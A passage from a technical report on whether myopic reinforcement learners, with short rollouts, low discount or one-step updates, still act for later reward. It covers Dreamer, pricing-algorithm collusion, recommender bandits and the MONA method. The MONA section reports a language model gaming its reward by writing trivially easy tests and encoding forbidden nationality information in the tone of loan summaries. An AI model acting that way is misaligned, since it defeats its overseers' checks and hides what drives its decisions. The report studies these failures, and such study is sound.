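4. It changes the policy in the direction that raises these returns, and it moves the value function toward them.

Dreamer's default settings are H = 15 and γ = 0.99. It holds each action for two steps of the physics simulation, so a rollout covers 30 of the 1,000 steps in an episode. About 86% of the total discount weight (0.99^15) falls on rewards beyond the end of the rollout, which can affect the policy only through the value function.

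The value function can cover that distance because rollouts start from states throughout the recorded experience. A rollout ends in a state much like those where others begin, and bootstrapping links them, as it linked the three-step episodes in the grid experiment of Pardo and colleagues. The training target includes the value of the last simulated state, so the learned values account for rewards beyond the rollout's 15 steps, even though the paper's formula for the value function counts only rewards within the rollout.

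Hafner and colleagues varied H for Dreamer and for two alternatives that used the same kind of world model. One alternative trained a policy without a value function, to maximize only the predicted reward within the rollout. The other, an earlier system called PlaNet, had no trained policy. Before each action, it searched for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward over the next H steps.

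Dreamer performed well even with short rollouts, and its scores depended much less on H than those of the alternatives. With H = 20, it beat both on 16 of 20 tasks and tied on the other four. The alternatives did well only on tasks an agent can solve by reacting to the present, such as making a two-legged walker move. They failed on tasks like Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must build momentum before it can swing upright. Hafner and colleagues call the resulting behavior shortsighted.

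Comparing Dreamer with the version without a value function is more informative than comparing it with PlaNet, which also chooses actions differently. The experiment measured scores, not how often an agent gave up immediate reward for more later. Still, the two trained policies came from similar world models and rollouts, and the failures occurred on the tasks that require preparation. Short-sightedness is therefore a much better explanation here than in the experiments where a low γ merely coincided with a low score.

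### Diamonds in Minecraft

A later version, DreamerV3, applied the same method to a far longer task. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained it to find a diamond in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations. The player must gather wood, craft tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps, or 30 minutes at 20 steps per second, and experienced human players need about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

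| Span | Steps | Time in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rollout | 16 | 0.8 seconds |
| Discount horizon at γ = 0.997 | 333 | 17 seconds |
| Experienced human's time to a diamond | about 24,000 | 20 minutes |
| Longest episode | 36,000 | 30 minutes |

All ten agents found at least one diamond within 100 million steps of training, but only 0.4% of episodes at the end of training included one.

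The value function lets an agent trained on 0.8-second rollouts act for rewards many seconds away, but not for a reward 20 minutes away. At γ = 0.997, a reward 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away keeps a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³², far too small for a neural network to learn from. The agents succeeded because the environment also rewards progress towards the diamond. An agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 12 milestones in an episode, from the first log to the diamond, so it has to look ahead only to the next few milestones.

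Even that takes some foresight, because the agent must collect several of certain items before it can reach the next milestone, and only the first of each earns a reward. The discount determines how much the agent should give up for a later reward. A diamond one minute away is worth about 0.027, so if the diamond is certain, the agent should accept losing two hearts of health now, at a penalty of 0.01 each. A diamond five minutes away is worth about 0.000000015, too little to justify losing even one.

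The discount factor alone did not determine an agent's progress. With the same γ of 0.997, PPO earned an average return of 5.1 and DreamerV3 earned 9.1. None of the PPO agents found a diamond.

DreamerV3 also does no lookahead when it plays. It simulates rollouts only during training, and during play it samples each action directly from the policy network. Limiting search depth in the deployed program would not affect it, because the policy has already learned during training to account for future outcomes.

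### When longer rollouts help and when they hurt

A value function does not always fully compensate for a short rollout. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Orsula, 2024), DreamerV3 agents learned to control a simulated robot arm that receives 50 commands per second. They trained with rollouts of 10, 25 or 50 steps, the longest covering one second of play. Each pair of agents then played 20 matches of 15 minutes.

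| Pairing | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50 steps against 25 | 3.9 : 2.0 |
| 50 steps against 10 | 3.6 : 1.8 |
| 25 steps against 10 | 4.3 : 3.7 |

Longer rollouts also made training more stable. Orsula reports changing few of DreamerV3's default settings, so γ was probably 0.997 for all three agents, which gives a horizon of almost seven seconds. If so, the agents had the same objective, and the one with 50-step rollouts learned it better. The benefit appeared mainly between 25 and 50 steps, since the 10-step and 25-step agents did about equally well against the strongest agent. Each setting apparently had only one training run, so the small difference between 10 and 25 steps may be due to chance.

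Looking more steps ahead can also make an agent worse, especially when it plans with an imperfect model. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner for simulated robots. Before each action, the planner runs six rounds of search, in which it proposes 128 action sequences, keeps the 16 best, and generates new sequences near those. It scores a sequence by its predicted rewards plus a learned terminal value. The planner looked six steps ahead during training. Afterwards, the researchers changed only this depth, without retraining the networks.

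| Task | Return at depth 6 | Best depth | Return at best depth | Return at depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | 58.9 | 12 | 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah Run | 184.4 | 14 | 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger Spin | 254.0 | 6 | 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher Easy | 150.6 | 6 | 150.6 | 126.0 |

Looking 20 steps ahead still beat the original depth on Cartpole but reduced the return on the other three tasks, by 86% on Finger Spin. It also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long to compute. The paper attributes the lower returns to prediction errors that build up as the model uses its own outputs as inputs. Between 5 and 20 simulated steps, the squared error in the predicted state grew five- to eightfold on every task. This fits the theoretical bounds on lookahead with a learned model.

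However, two features of the test favor shallow search. The networks learned from data collected by a six-step planner, which may have suited them to that depth. The number of candidate sequences also stayed at 128, although a 20-step sequence contains more than three times as many actions as a six-step one, so some of the loss at depth 20 may come from a weaker search rather than a worse model. More candidates or a more accurate model could increase the best depth.

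In both experiments, a value estimate covered the rewards after the last simulated step. At γ = 0.99, that estimate carried 94% of the discount weight for the six-step planner and 82% for the 20-step planner. The best depth in such a sweep therefore shows when the planner should switch from simulating with its model to using its value function. It doesn't show how far ahead the task requires an agent to look. Choosing a shallow search for its higher score may improve the agent's long-run performance without making it more short-sighted.

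### Fewer links in the chain of updates

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied a similar question for learners that have no model. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In the hardest, a robot arm has to arrange eight cubes. Two others are versions of a button puzzle, and in the fourth a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze.

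Four standard methods failed to solve the full set even with a billion steps, and none had any success with the eight cubes. Networks up to 35 times larger helped somewhat on some tasks but did not solve the problem. The same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with fewer cubes or buttons, so Park and colleagues suspected that the long horizon caused the failures.

They tested this with an artificial task called the combination lock. Its states form a line, and each state has two actions. The correct one moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained DQN with one-step targets and with 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. Both learners used γ = 1, so neither discounted future rewards.

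The one-step learner's success fell faster than the 64-step learner's as the lock grew longer. Its estimates matched their targets about as closely as the 64-step learner's did, but they were much further from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the goal.

Error builds up here as it does in a long corridor. If every update overshoots by 0.01, the error at the start of a 4,096-state lock is about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. Changing the network size or the learning rate did little to help the one-step learner.

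The design of the recordings may exaggerate the difference in success. Each 64-step recording contained either 64 correct actions or 64 wrong ones. A single wrong action at the start of the lock wastes only one step, but in these recordings 63 more wrong actions always followed it, so the target made the mistake look 64 steps worse than the correct action. A larger gap is easier to learn. The one-step learner had to detect a gap of 1 in the state where its errors were largest.

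Park and colleagues then applied the idea to the robots. In one comparison, they changed only the length of the targets in a standard actor-critic method, from one step to 25 or 50, which substantially improved its results on many of the tasks. They separately split the policy in two, with a high-level policy that chooses a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and a low-level policy that chooses the actions to get there. Their own method, SHARSA, combines this hierarchy with long targets. It considers 32 possible subgoals and picks the one with the highest estimated value.

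The hierarchy was essential for the cubes. A fifth of the way through training on a billion recorded steps, SHARSA and a hierarchical policy that only imitated the recordings each succeeded in 20% of attempts. Every method without a hierarchy was still at 0%, including the one with long targets. On the smaller button puzzle, SHARSA had reached 93% at that point, compared with 19% for the actor-critic method with one-step targets and 20% with long targets. Still, no method fully solved all four tasks by the end of training.

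In the paper's title, "horizon" means the number of value updates between a reward and an early decision, or the distance at which a policy must aim, not the horizon of the objective. On the four robot tasks, γ was 0.999 for both short and long targets, so rewards 1,000 steps away still counted. Reducing the horizon in the title's sense made agents better at pursuing distant goals, which is the opposite of what a safety researcher would want from a short horizon.

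Training on distant goals can also make a policy worse at reaching near ones. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on recordings labeled with goals at various distances. In the tests, a perfect planner gave every policy a series of only nearby subgoals. Policies trained by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been more distant. The drop was smaller for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

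Zhou and colleagues explain that a distant goal often gives little information about the next action. If the goal is to have three objects in their places, the robot may be able to move them in any of six orders, so the goal does not determine which object to pick up first. A policy trained on many such goals learns to rely more on the current state and less on the goal. This offers one explanation for why subgoals help, since each gives the low-level policy more information about what to do next.

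### When short segments hide the difference

Learning from short segments can fail completely if the segments leave out information that the agent needs. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, construct simple tasks in which good and bad policies produce identical segments, so a learner cannot work out which policy is better, however much data it has.

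In one construction, the agent first chooses left or right. Either way, it walks down the same corridor, with no further choices. At the end, it receives a reward of 1 if it went left and 0 if it went right. If the learner sees only segments that begin after the first choice, every segment looks the same. Nidadala and Guthi call a problem "H-sufficient" if policies with different total rewards always differ in some segment of length H, which rules out this case.

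A second construction changes the objective. At each step, a greedy action gives a reward of 1 and a patient action gives 0, but taking the greedy action even once leads to a large penalty at the end. With 11 choices and a penalty of 100, a learner that adds up only the rewards before the penalty ranks the greedy policy higher, at 11 to the patient policy's 0. Including the penalty, the totals are −89 and 0.

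The second construction does not apply directly to methods like those of Park and colleagues, although Nidadala and Guthi present their results as a limit on such methods. The construction assumes that only the rewards within a segment count, whereas Park and colleagues add a value estimate at the end of each segment. This estimate can carry the penalty back to the greedy action if the state records whether the agent has been greedy. Dreamer with its value function differs from Dreamer without it in the same way.

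The left-or-right example is also weaker than it appears, because a learner whose data never include the first choice cannot learn to make it, however long the segments are. The argument becomes stronger if the segments include the choice but the corridor states don't record it. If the recordings contain both choices equally often, the learner values the shared corridor at 0.5, so both actions get a target of 0.5 and the learner cannot tell them apart. With complete returns, the targets would be 1 for left and 0 for right.

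Bootstrapping can therefore help an agent trained on short segments account for outcomes beyond them only if each state contains the information that matters later. If states lack that information, short segments limit the agent's foresight much more, for distant harms as well as distant rewards.

### A second meaning of "effective horizon"

In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) use "effective horizon" for a property of the task. It is roughly the number of steps a planner must search to find the best next action if it estimates the rewards after those steps from random play. Until now, this report has used the term for how far ahead a discounted learner looks.

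In the corridor with the side exit, searching one step ahead is enough. Once the agent has stepped forward from state 1, it has no more choices, so even random play reaches the final reward. Now suppose that states 2 to 5 each have an exit too, with no reward. Without discounting, a planner that searches one step ahead compares 0.1 for the first exit with 0.0625 for stepping forward, since random play has a 1/16 chance of getting from state 2 to the end. It therefore takes the exit. A planner that searches two steps ahead can get to state 3, from which random play has a 1/8 chance of success, so it values stepping forward at 0.125 and does so.

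A two-step search is thus enough to find a reward five steps away. In practice, the planner would need many random trials to distinguish 0.125 from 0.1, and the full definition of the effective horizon also accounts for this number of trials.

Laidlaw and colleagues computed the measure for 155 deterministic problems drawn from common benchmarks. In many of them, a one-step search was enough because the action that looked best when followed by random play was also the best action overall. PPO and DQN tended to succeed on these problems and fail on the others.

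The two meanings have almost opposite implications for a designer who wants to limit foresight. In Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, a short effective horizon means that even a shallow search is enough to act well over the whole task, because the agent can already tell from random play which actions lead to later rewards.

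## Experiments in which one-step learners act for later reward

In several experiments, learners with γ = 0 gave up immediate reward in ways that raised their later reward. They did not need to look ahead, because later reward influenced them through the data they learned from, a process that selected among learners, or the reward itself.

### A game against one's own past self

Krueger and colleagues built a small test based on the prisoner's dilemma. In the usual version of this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous action, which it cannot observe. The reward at each step depends on both actions:

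| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so an agent that exactly maximizes discounted reward cooperates at any γ above 0.5 and defects at any γ below it. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −0.5. At γ = 0 the agent should defect every time, so a learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

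REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, passes the test. Its policy is a single adjustable number that sets the probability of defecting. As long as this probability stays roughly constant, the previous action is independent of the current one and affects the rewards for cooperating and defecting equally. Defecting therefore earns 0.5 more on average, and the updates make the policy more likely to defect. With γ = 0 and no outer loop, the learners almost never settled on cooperation.

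### Why Q-learning can settle on cooperation

The result was different for Q-learning at γ = 0, which kept cooperating on 80% to 90% of steps in three of five runs and learned to defect in the other two.

This learner stores one estimate per action, the average of all the rewards that action has brought so far. It acts at random on 10% of steps and otherwise takes the action with the higher estimate, called the greedy action. Half of the random choices also match the greedy action, so the learner takes it 95% of the time. The average reward for each action then depends on which action is greedy:

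| Greedy action | Average reward for cooperating | Average reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Defect | −0.95 | −0.45 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows. However, most of the learner's experience of cooperating comes from periods when cooperation was greedy, and most of its experience of defecting comes from periods when defection was greedy. Cooperation therefore looks better, because its estimated value mostly reflects rewards of −0.05, while the estimate for defection mostly reflects rewards of −0.45.

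The learner also returns to cooperation whenever the estimate for defecting becomes higher. While cooperation is the greedy action, its estimate stays near zero, and an occasional random defection earns 0.5 and raises the estimate for defecting. Eventually defection becomes the greedy action. The first defection still earns 0.5, but each one after it earns −0.5 because it follows another defection. The estimate for defecting averages few observations, so it falls quickly, and cooperation becomes greedy again. The first step back to cooperation earns −1, but this barely changes an average over many earlier steps.

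If we ignore the steps just after a switch, the two estimates are equal, at about −0.05, when the agent cooperates on about 89% of steps. In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed close to this value, at around −0.07. In this calculation, the estimates are also equal at about 11% cooperation. An agent that has cooperated less than this keeps defecting, because its experience of cooperating comes mostly from steps that followed a defection.

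Early experience therefore matters a great deal. Krueger and colleagues gave each learner an artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and set its first "previous action" to cooperate. The agent always learned to defect without such a start, but 10 of 30 learners in the full set of runs came to cooperate most of the time with it. Cooperation also persisted when runs were extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, though this doesn't prove that it would last forever.

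The failure comes from missing information. If the agent could see its previous action and kept separate estimates for the two cases, defecting would have the higher estimate in both, at 0.5 versus 0 and −0.5 versus −1. Updating the estimates for both actions at every step, using the reward each would have earned, would also keep the estimate for defecting 0.5 higher.

### Selection as an outer loop

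Population-based training (PBT) trains many learners in parallel and adds an outer loop that selects among them. After every interval of T steps, it does the following:

1. Score each learner.
2. Replace the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including both their policies and their settings, such as the learning rate.
3. Randomly adjust the settings of all learners.

Krueger and colleagues applied population-based training (PBT) to the REINFORCE learners that had passed the test, still with γ = 0. They scored each learner by its reward on the last step of the PBT interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

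This happens because learners that cooperate more get higher scores. A learner that cooperates with probability p receives an average reward of (p − 1)/2 per step, so one that cooperates 90% of the time averages −0.05 and one that cooperates 10% of the time averages −0.45. Each learner's own updates push it toward defecting, but selection favors the learners that cooperate. Shorter intervals give selection more opportunities to act between these updates. Larger populations are more likely to contain a few strong cooperators for PBT to copy.

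PBT's longer time scale partly explains the cooperation, but cooperation also appeared at T = 1, when each score covers only one step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting, scores 0.5, and PBT copies it over another agent. On the next step, the new defector scores 0.5 because it cooperated on the previous step, but the original defector scores −0.5. If we continue the example, both defectors then score −0.5, less than the remaining cooperators, and PBT replaces them with cooperators one at a time. Selection favors cooperation here because an agent's current policy usually indicates what it did on the previous step.

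Two control experiments separated these explanations. In the first, a second REINFORCE learner replaced PBT as the outer loop and adjusted the policies to maximize total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1, so a longer scoring period can produce cooperation without PBT's copying. The second, the Q-learning experiment, had no outer loop, so it depended only on the correlation between past and present actions.

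The same problem arose in supervised learning. Krueger and colleagues asked a learner to predict two random numbers with an average of zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict on the next step by removing its randomness. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but learners trained with population-based training (PBT) often did, accepting a larger error now for a smaller one later.

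### Swapping environments between learners

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next reward of whichever learner enters that copy next. If there are more learners than steps in an interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection. Cooperation therefore raises a competitor's score and lowers the cooperator's own.

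Swapping reduced cooperation under PBT almost to the level of ordinary training. A population of ten learners with T = 1 was an exception and still cooperated on up to 20% of steps. Swapping also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run, because a learner's previous action no longer determined its present reward.

It did not work in their simulated news recommender. The simulation has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on one of the articles. Seeing an article increases that reader type's interest in the article's subject, and types that like what they see visit more often. The recommender is a small neural network that learns only to predict the current click.

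PBT selected among 20 such recommenders by accuracy every ten steps. With PBT, the recommenders learned faster and predicted more accurately than without it, but they also changed the mix of readers faster and shifted readers' interests further. After a few hundred steps, almost all visits typically came from a single type of reader.

More drift could result from better predictions alone, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. At accuracies below 60%, there was less drift with PBT than with ordinary training, and above 60% there was more. This suggests that PBT selected recommenders partly for making readers easier to predict. The designers built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about what selection favors, not about how real readers change.

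Context swapping had no clear effect on the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly interfered with learning. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverge, so a recommender that suits one audience may suit another badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, every copy calls for the same behavior.

### Pricing algorithms with shorter and shorter horizons

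Economists have studied a similar question with two learners that compete on price. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can raise its immediate profit by undercutting the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that each chose one of 15 prices at every step. Each firm used Q-learning, observed both firms' last prices and received its own profit as the reward. At γ = 0.95, profit averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, on a scale where 0% is the competitive outcome of a single round and 100% is the outcome if the firms acted as a joint monopoly.

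As they lowered γ, this figure fell smoothly to 16% at γ = 0.35. It then rose slightly as γ approached zero, although a firm with γ = 0 has no reason to avoid undercutting. Some of this small remaining effect may come from the limited choice of prices, since both firms would reach about 12% by choosing the closest available price above the competitive one.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that the rise occurs because γ also affects the speed of learning. In a steady state, a new reward has a relative weight of α(1 − γ) in the estimate. With their learning rate of α = 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at γ = 0.95 and 20 times as large, 0.15, at γ = 0. Such fast updating can disrupt learning while both firms are still trying many prices at random. Changing γ can therefore change an agent's behavior through the learning process, even when the new γ gives the agent no reason to act differently.

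### Whether one-step learners truly collude

Calvano and colleagues define collusion as high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment, in which firms keep prices high because undercutting would bring losses later. A learner with γ = 0 gives those later losses no weight, so the scheme cannot deter it from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues therefore question a 2008 experiment in which Waltman and Kaymak reported collusion among Q-learners and found an even stronger effect when the learners were myopic and had no memory. Those learners may have failed to find the best strategy.

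*Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls high prices "genuine" if they depend on punishment and "spurious" if they persist because the algorithms never discover that undercutting is profitable. In one case it calls spurious, Q-learners lock in high prices once they stop experimenting.

Spurious collusion is still a failure for a designer who relies on γ = 0 to keep an agent short-sighted, because both firms give up the immediate gain from undercutting and earn more over time as a result. Spurious and genuine collusion may need different remedies, since better learning should remove the first but may leave the second in place.

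As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that myopic learners reach competitive prices if they also update their estimates at every step for the prices they did not choose. The same remedy would make the Q-learner defect against its past self. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that those algorithms explored mechanically, whereas algorithms that explore at random learn genuine collusion. Their reply defends the result for far-sighted learners but does not rule out that one-step learners' high prices are spurious.

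*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how such prices can arise without punishment. It analyzes two Q-learners with no memory of past play. Each starts every round with $2 and either keeps it or puts it into a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor g between 1 and 2, then split equally. A player always earns more in that round by keeping the money, but both earn more when both contribute than when neither does.

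In simulations with large values of g, the learners contributed most of the time, in irregular cycles. While both contribute, each forms a high estimate of the reward from contributing. Eventually one starts to keep its money, the other soon follows, and their estimates of the reward from keeping it fall. Neither then contributes often enough to lower its estimate for contributing, so both go back to contributing. Krueger and colleagues found the same cycle without a second player.

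The simulations used γ = 0.9, but these learners cannot plan ahead at any γ. They have no memory, so they face the same situation in every round, and the same estimate of future reward enters the target whichever action they choose. Banchio and Mantegazza prove, in a continuous-time approximation where both learners start with the same estimates, that cooperation can persist if the exploration rate is below 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is two thirds for g = 1.8. Neither this threshold nor the predicted share of time spent cooperating depends on γ, so the result also covers γ = 0.

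Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that memoryless Q-learners in a class of pricing games, including the prisoner's dilemma, eventually settle on the competitive outcome if they keep exploring at a very low rate. If exploration stops completely, they can remain at a high price forever.

As γ rises, the expected time for the learners to reach the competitive price increases extremely fast. Undercutting gradually lowers their inflated estimates for low prices, but trying an unprofitable price can raise that price's estimate again, because the target includes γ times the learner's highest estimate. This effect grows with γ. At γ = 0 the target contains only the profit just earned, so high prices should disappear fastest.

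In their theories, Banchio and Mantegazza assume that each update changes an estimate only slightly, while Xu and Zhao assume large updates and rare exploration. The Q-learner of Krueger and colleagues is closer to the first case because it averages over its whole past, so its updates get smaller over time.

Even for far-sighted learners, it is unclear how much foresight contributes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' environment at γ = 0.95, then tested the policies with learning turned off. When they forced one firm to undercut for a single step, the other usually cut its price too, and the deviation was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. This matches the original evidence for punishment. But a forced price increase, which a cartel would have no reason to punish, led to a similar price cut in 960 pairs.

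They also calculated each firm's best possible response to its partner's fixed policy. Switching to that response would have raised the firm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average, usually through deviations the learners had never tried. In five pairs trained until their policies stabilized, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. When they matched firms from separate training runs, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. The reaction to undercutting therefore deters one simple deviation but does not make high prices the best choice. If prices are high at γ = 0.95 partly because the learners never tried better alternatives, the fall in prices at lower γ is a poor measure of how much foresight was lost.

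### When high prices pay immediately

A one-step learner can help to keep prices high without giving up immediate reward. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) model a financial market with two learners that each maximize the expected increase in their wealth over the next step. The market maker decides how strongly trades move the price, and the other learner decides how much to buy or sell.

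Trades take place at the expected next price, so neither side expects to profit from the trade itself. Each learner's expected gain is the expected price change times the amount of the asset it holds. If one holds 30 units and the other 70, an expected rise of $1 increases the first learner's expected wealth by $30 and the second's by $70. Both therefore benefit immediately from pushing the price up. Foscari and colleagues prove that a standard gradient method with sufficiently limited noise reaches strategies that keep pushing the price further above the level that outside events alone would set.

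Maximizing long-run wealth leads to the same set of strategies, so changing the horizon would not remove the overpricing. The incentive disappears in markets where total holdings are zero, such as prediction markets, where every bet has someone on the other side. The model leaves out many forces that limit real prices, and the authors present it as a proof of concept. The model also shows why cooperation between agents is weak evidence of far-sightedness unless one checks what each agent earns when it cooperates.

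### Foresight in an overseer's reward

*MONA* deliberately puts foresight into the reward by combining one-step updates (γ = 0) with an overseer's approval. The researchers tested the method on a two-step coding task with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first step, the model writes ten test cases for a programming problem, and another language model rewards it for valid, correct tests. In the second step, it writes a program and is rewarded for passing its own tests. The first reward serves as the overseer's approval, but it is incomplete because it ignores whether the tests cover the whole problem.

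Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits the tests with the reward for the program, taught the model to cheat by writing tests that were correct but very easy to pass, for example because they all had the same answer. The model's measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The one-step version used the same rewards but did not credit the tests with the program's reward. Over ten training runs for each method, it had a lower measured reward but produced better programs. The cheating strategy appeared during training with both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

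The researchers prompted the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. This prompt may have affected what the model explored. One-step training also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the second step, for instance, the model could write a program that simply contains the expected answers to its tests.

A second experiment shows how much the source of the approval matters. The model first summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses only the summary to decide whether to accept the application. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It made the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh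 one, then used the difference to decide. One-step training with approval from a monitor did not produce this behavior.

The researchers then changed only the source of the approval. A frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the score of that decision became the reward for the summary. The summary writer still trained with one-step updates, but it again learned to reveal nationality through tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the decisions changed.

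The frozen copy could not learn a new code, but it already responded to a positive or negative tone. It made its decision after the summary, but the outcome of that decision counted toward the summary's immediate reward, so γ = 0 did not exclude it. This finding supports the method's rule that the overseer must judge each action without waiting for its outcome.

### The evidence for each channel

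The best evidence comes from experiments that left γ at zero and changed one part of the training, either by adding an outer loop or by changing the source of approval. The evidence for correlation in the data is weaker because the Q-learner cooperated only after a special start, although the theory of memoryless learners supports it. The pricing experiments are harder to interpret because γ also changes how fast the learners adapt.

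| Channel | Evidence at γ = 0 | What blocked it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between an agent's past and present actions | 10 of 30 Q-learning runs mostly cooperated | Context swapping; in pricing, updating the estimates for all actions |
| Outer-loop selection | REINFORCE learners cooperated under PBT; in the recommender, PBT increased drift | Context swapping in the small tests, but not in the recommender |
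| Foresight inside the reward | Approval based on a frozen model's decisions brought back hidden signals about nationality | Approval that did not depend on outcomes |

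## Bandits in deployed recommendation and health systems

Contextual bandits choose news articles for websites and messages for health apps. Several of their designers suspected that an action affects how a user behaves later, so they added an estimate of that effect but kept a learner that looks only one step ahead.

### Clicks on Yahoo's front page

Li and colleagues designed LinUCB for the Today Module, the most prominent panel on Yahoo's front page. Editors refreshed a small pool of articles every hour, and the algorithm picked which one to highlight for each visitor. The reward counted only clicks, not whether the visitor finished the article or came back the next day.

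They tested LinUCB on recordings. In May 2009, Yahoo picked articles at random for a random sample of page views and logged the clicks. The replay test goes through this log one event at a time:

1. Give the algorithm the information about the next visitor and the available articles.
2. If it picks the article that the visitor actually saw, record the result and let the algorithm learn from it.
3. If it picks a different article, skip the event.

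With a pool of 20 articles, about one event in 20 survives.

The main test used about 36 million events from one week. The baseline was ε-greedy, which usually shows the article with the highest click rate so far and sometimes a random one. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for random articles. These rates apply to traffic where the system shows its best guess and explores only on a separate group of visitors.

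| Algorithm | Uses visitor information | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | No | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| ε-greedy | Yes | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB with features shared across articles | Yes | 1.73 | 1.48 |

LinUCB's click rate was 12.5% above the baseline's. Most of this gain came from using information about the visitor, since ε-greedy with the same information gained 10.8%. LinUCB's exploration method mattered more when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the version with shared features beat the baseline by 20%.

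The replay test assumes that visits are independent, so it cannot detect delayed effects. The next visitor in the log is the same person whichever article the algorithm chose for the previous visitor. Yahoo also sampled page views instead of people, so a visitor who refreshed the page might leave the sample. If an article attracted clicks but made readers less likely to return, its score would not fall.

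### Rewards that predict later engagement

Recommender designers have tried to account for more than the immediate click in at least two ways. In 2019, researchers at Google described a policy-gradient recommender for YouTube. Policy-gradient methods can credit a recommendation with later rewards. In 2023, researchers at Spotify described bandits whose reward is a prediction of engagement weeks later.

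A system of the second kind could recommend podcasts as follows, with 60 days as the period of interest:

1. Collect records of past users for whom the full 60 days are known. Train a model to predict how many days they listened from what they did in the first few days after a recommendation.
2. Recommend a show to a new user.
3. After a few days, feed the user's early behavior into the model. Its prediction is the reward.
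4. Update the bandit's estimate for that show and that type of user, and use the new estimate for later recommendations.

Suppose 30% of users play the first show when they see it, and those who do listen on one further day on average. Only 20% play the second show, but they listen on six further days on average. A bandit that maximizes plays picks the first show, which gets 0.3 plays per recommendation compared with 0.2 for the second. If the reward is an accurate prediction of later listening, the bandit picks the second show, which leads to 1.2 further days of listening per recommendation compared with 0.3 for the first.

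The learner is the same one-step bandit in both cases. The 60-day horizon comes entirely from the prediction, just as a shaping reward can make a myopic learner account for later outcomes. Determining the system's horizon therefore requires knowing what the prediction model was trained to predict.

Unlike a directly observed reward, the prediction also reflects what past users did under an older recommender, and it may rest on a correlation. If loyal listeners tend to finish episodes, the model may give a high score to any finished episode. The bandit could then favor very short episodes, which people finish easily, without increasing listening over the 60 days.

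By the causal-path test of Farquhar and colleagues, the 60-day prediction, unlike a click reward, also gives the bandit an incentive to produce whatever early behavior the model associates with a lasting habit.

### HeartSteps: a higher bar for each message

Designers of health apps have mostly worried that too many messages will, over time, annoy people or teach them to ignore the app. In the second version of HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages physical activity, an algorithm decides five times a day whether to suggest a walk. Its reward is the logarithm of the user's step count over the next 30 minutes. A suggestion tends to raise this reward a little, so an algorithm that optimizes only for the next half hour may send too many.

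The designers had some evidence of this problem. In the first version, 37 adults received suggestions with a probability of 30% at each decision time for six weeks. Suggestions appeared to work less well when a user had recently received many, and later rewards were lower.

Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, summarize a user's recent messages in a single number, the dosage X:

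X(t+1) = 0.95·X(t) + 1 if the app has sent a suggestion since the last decision time, and 0.95·X(t) otherwise

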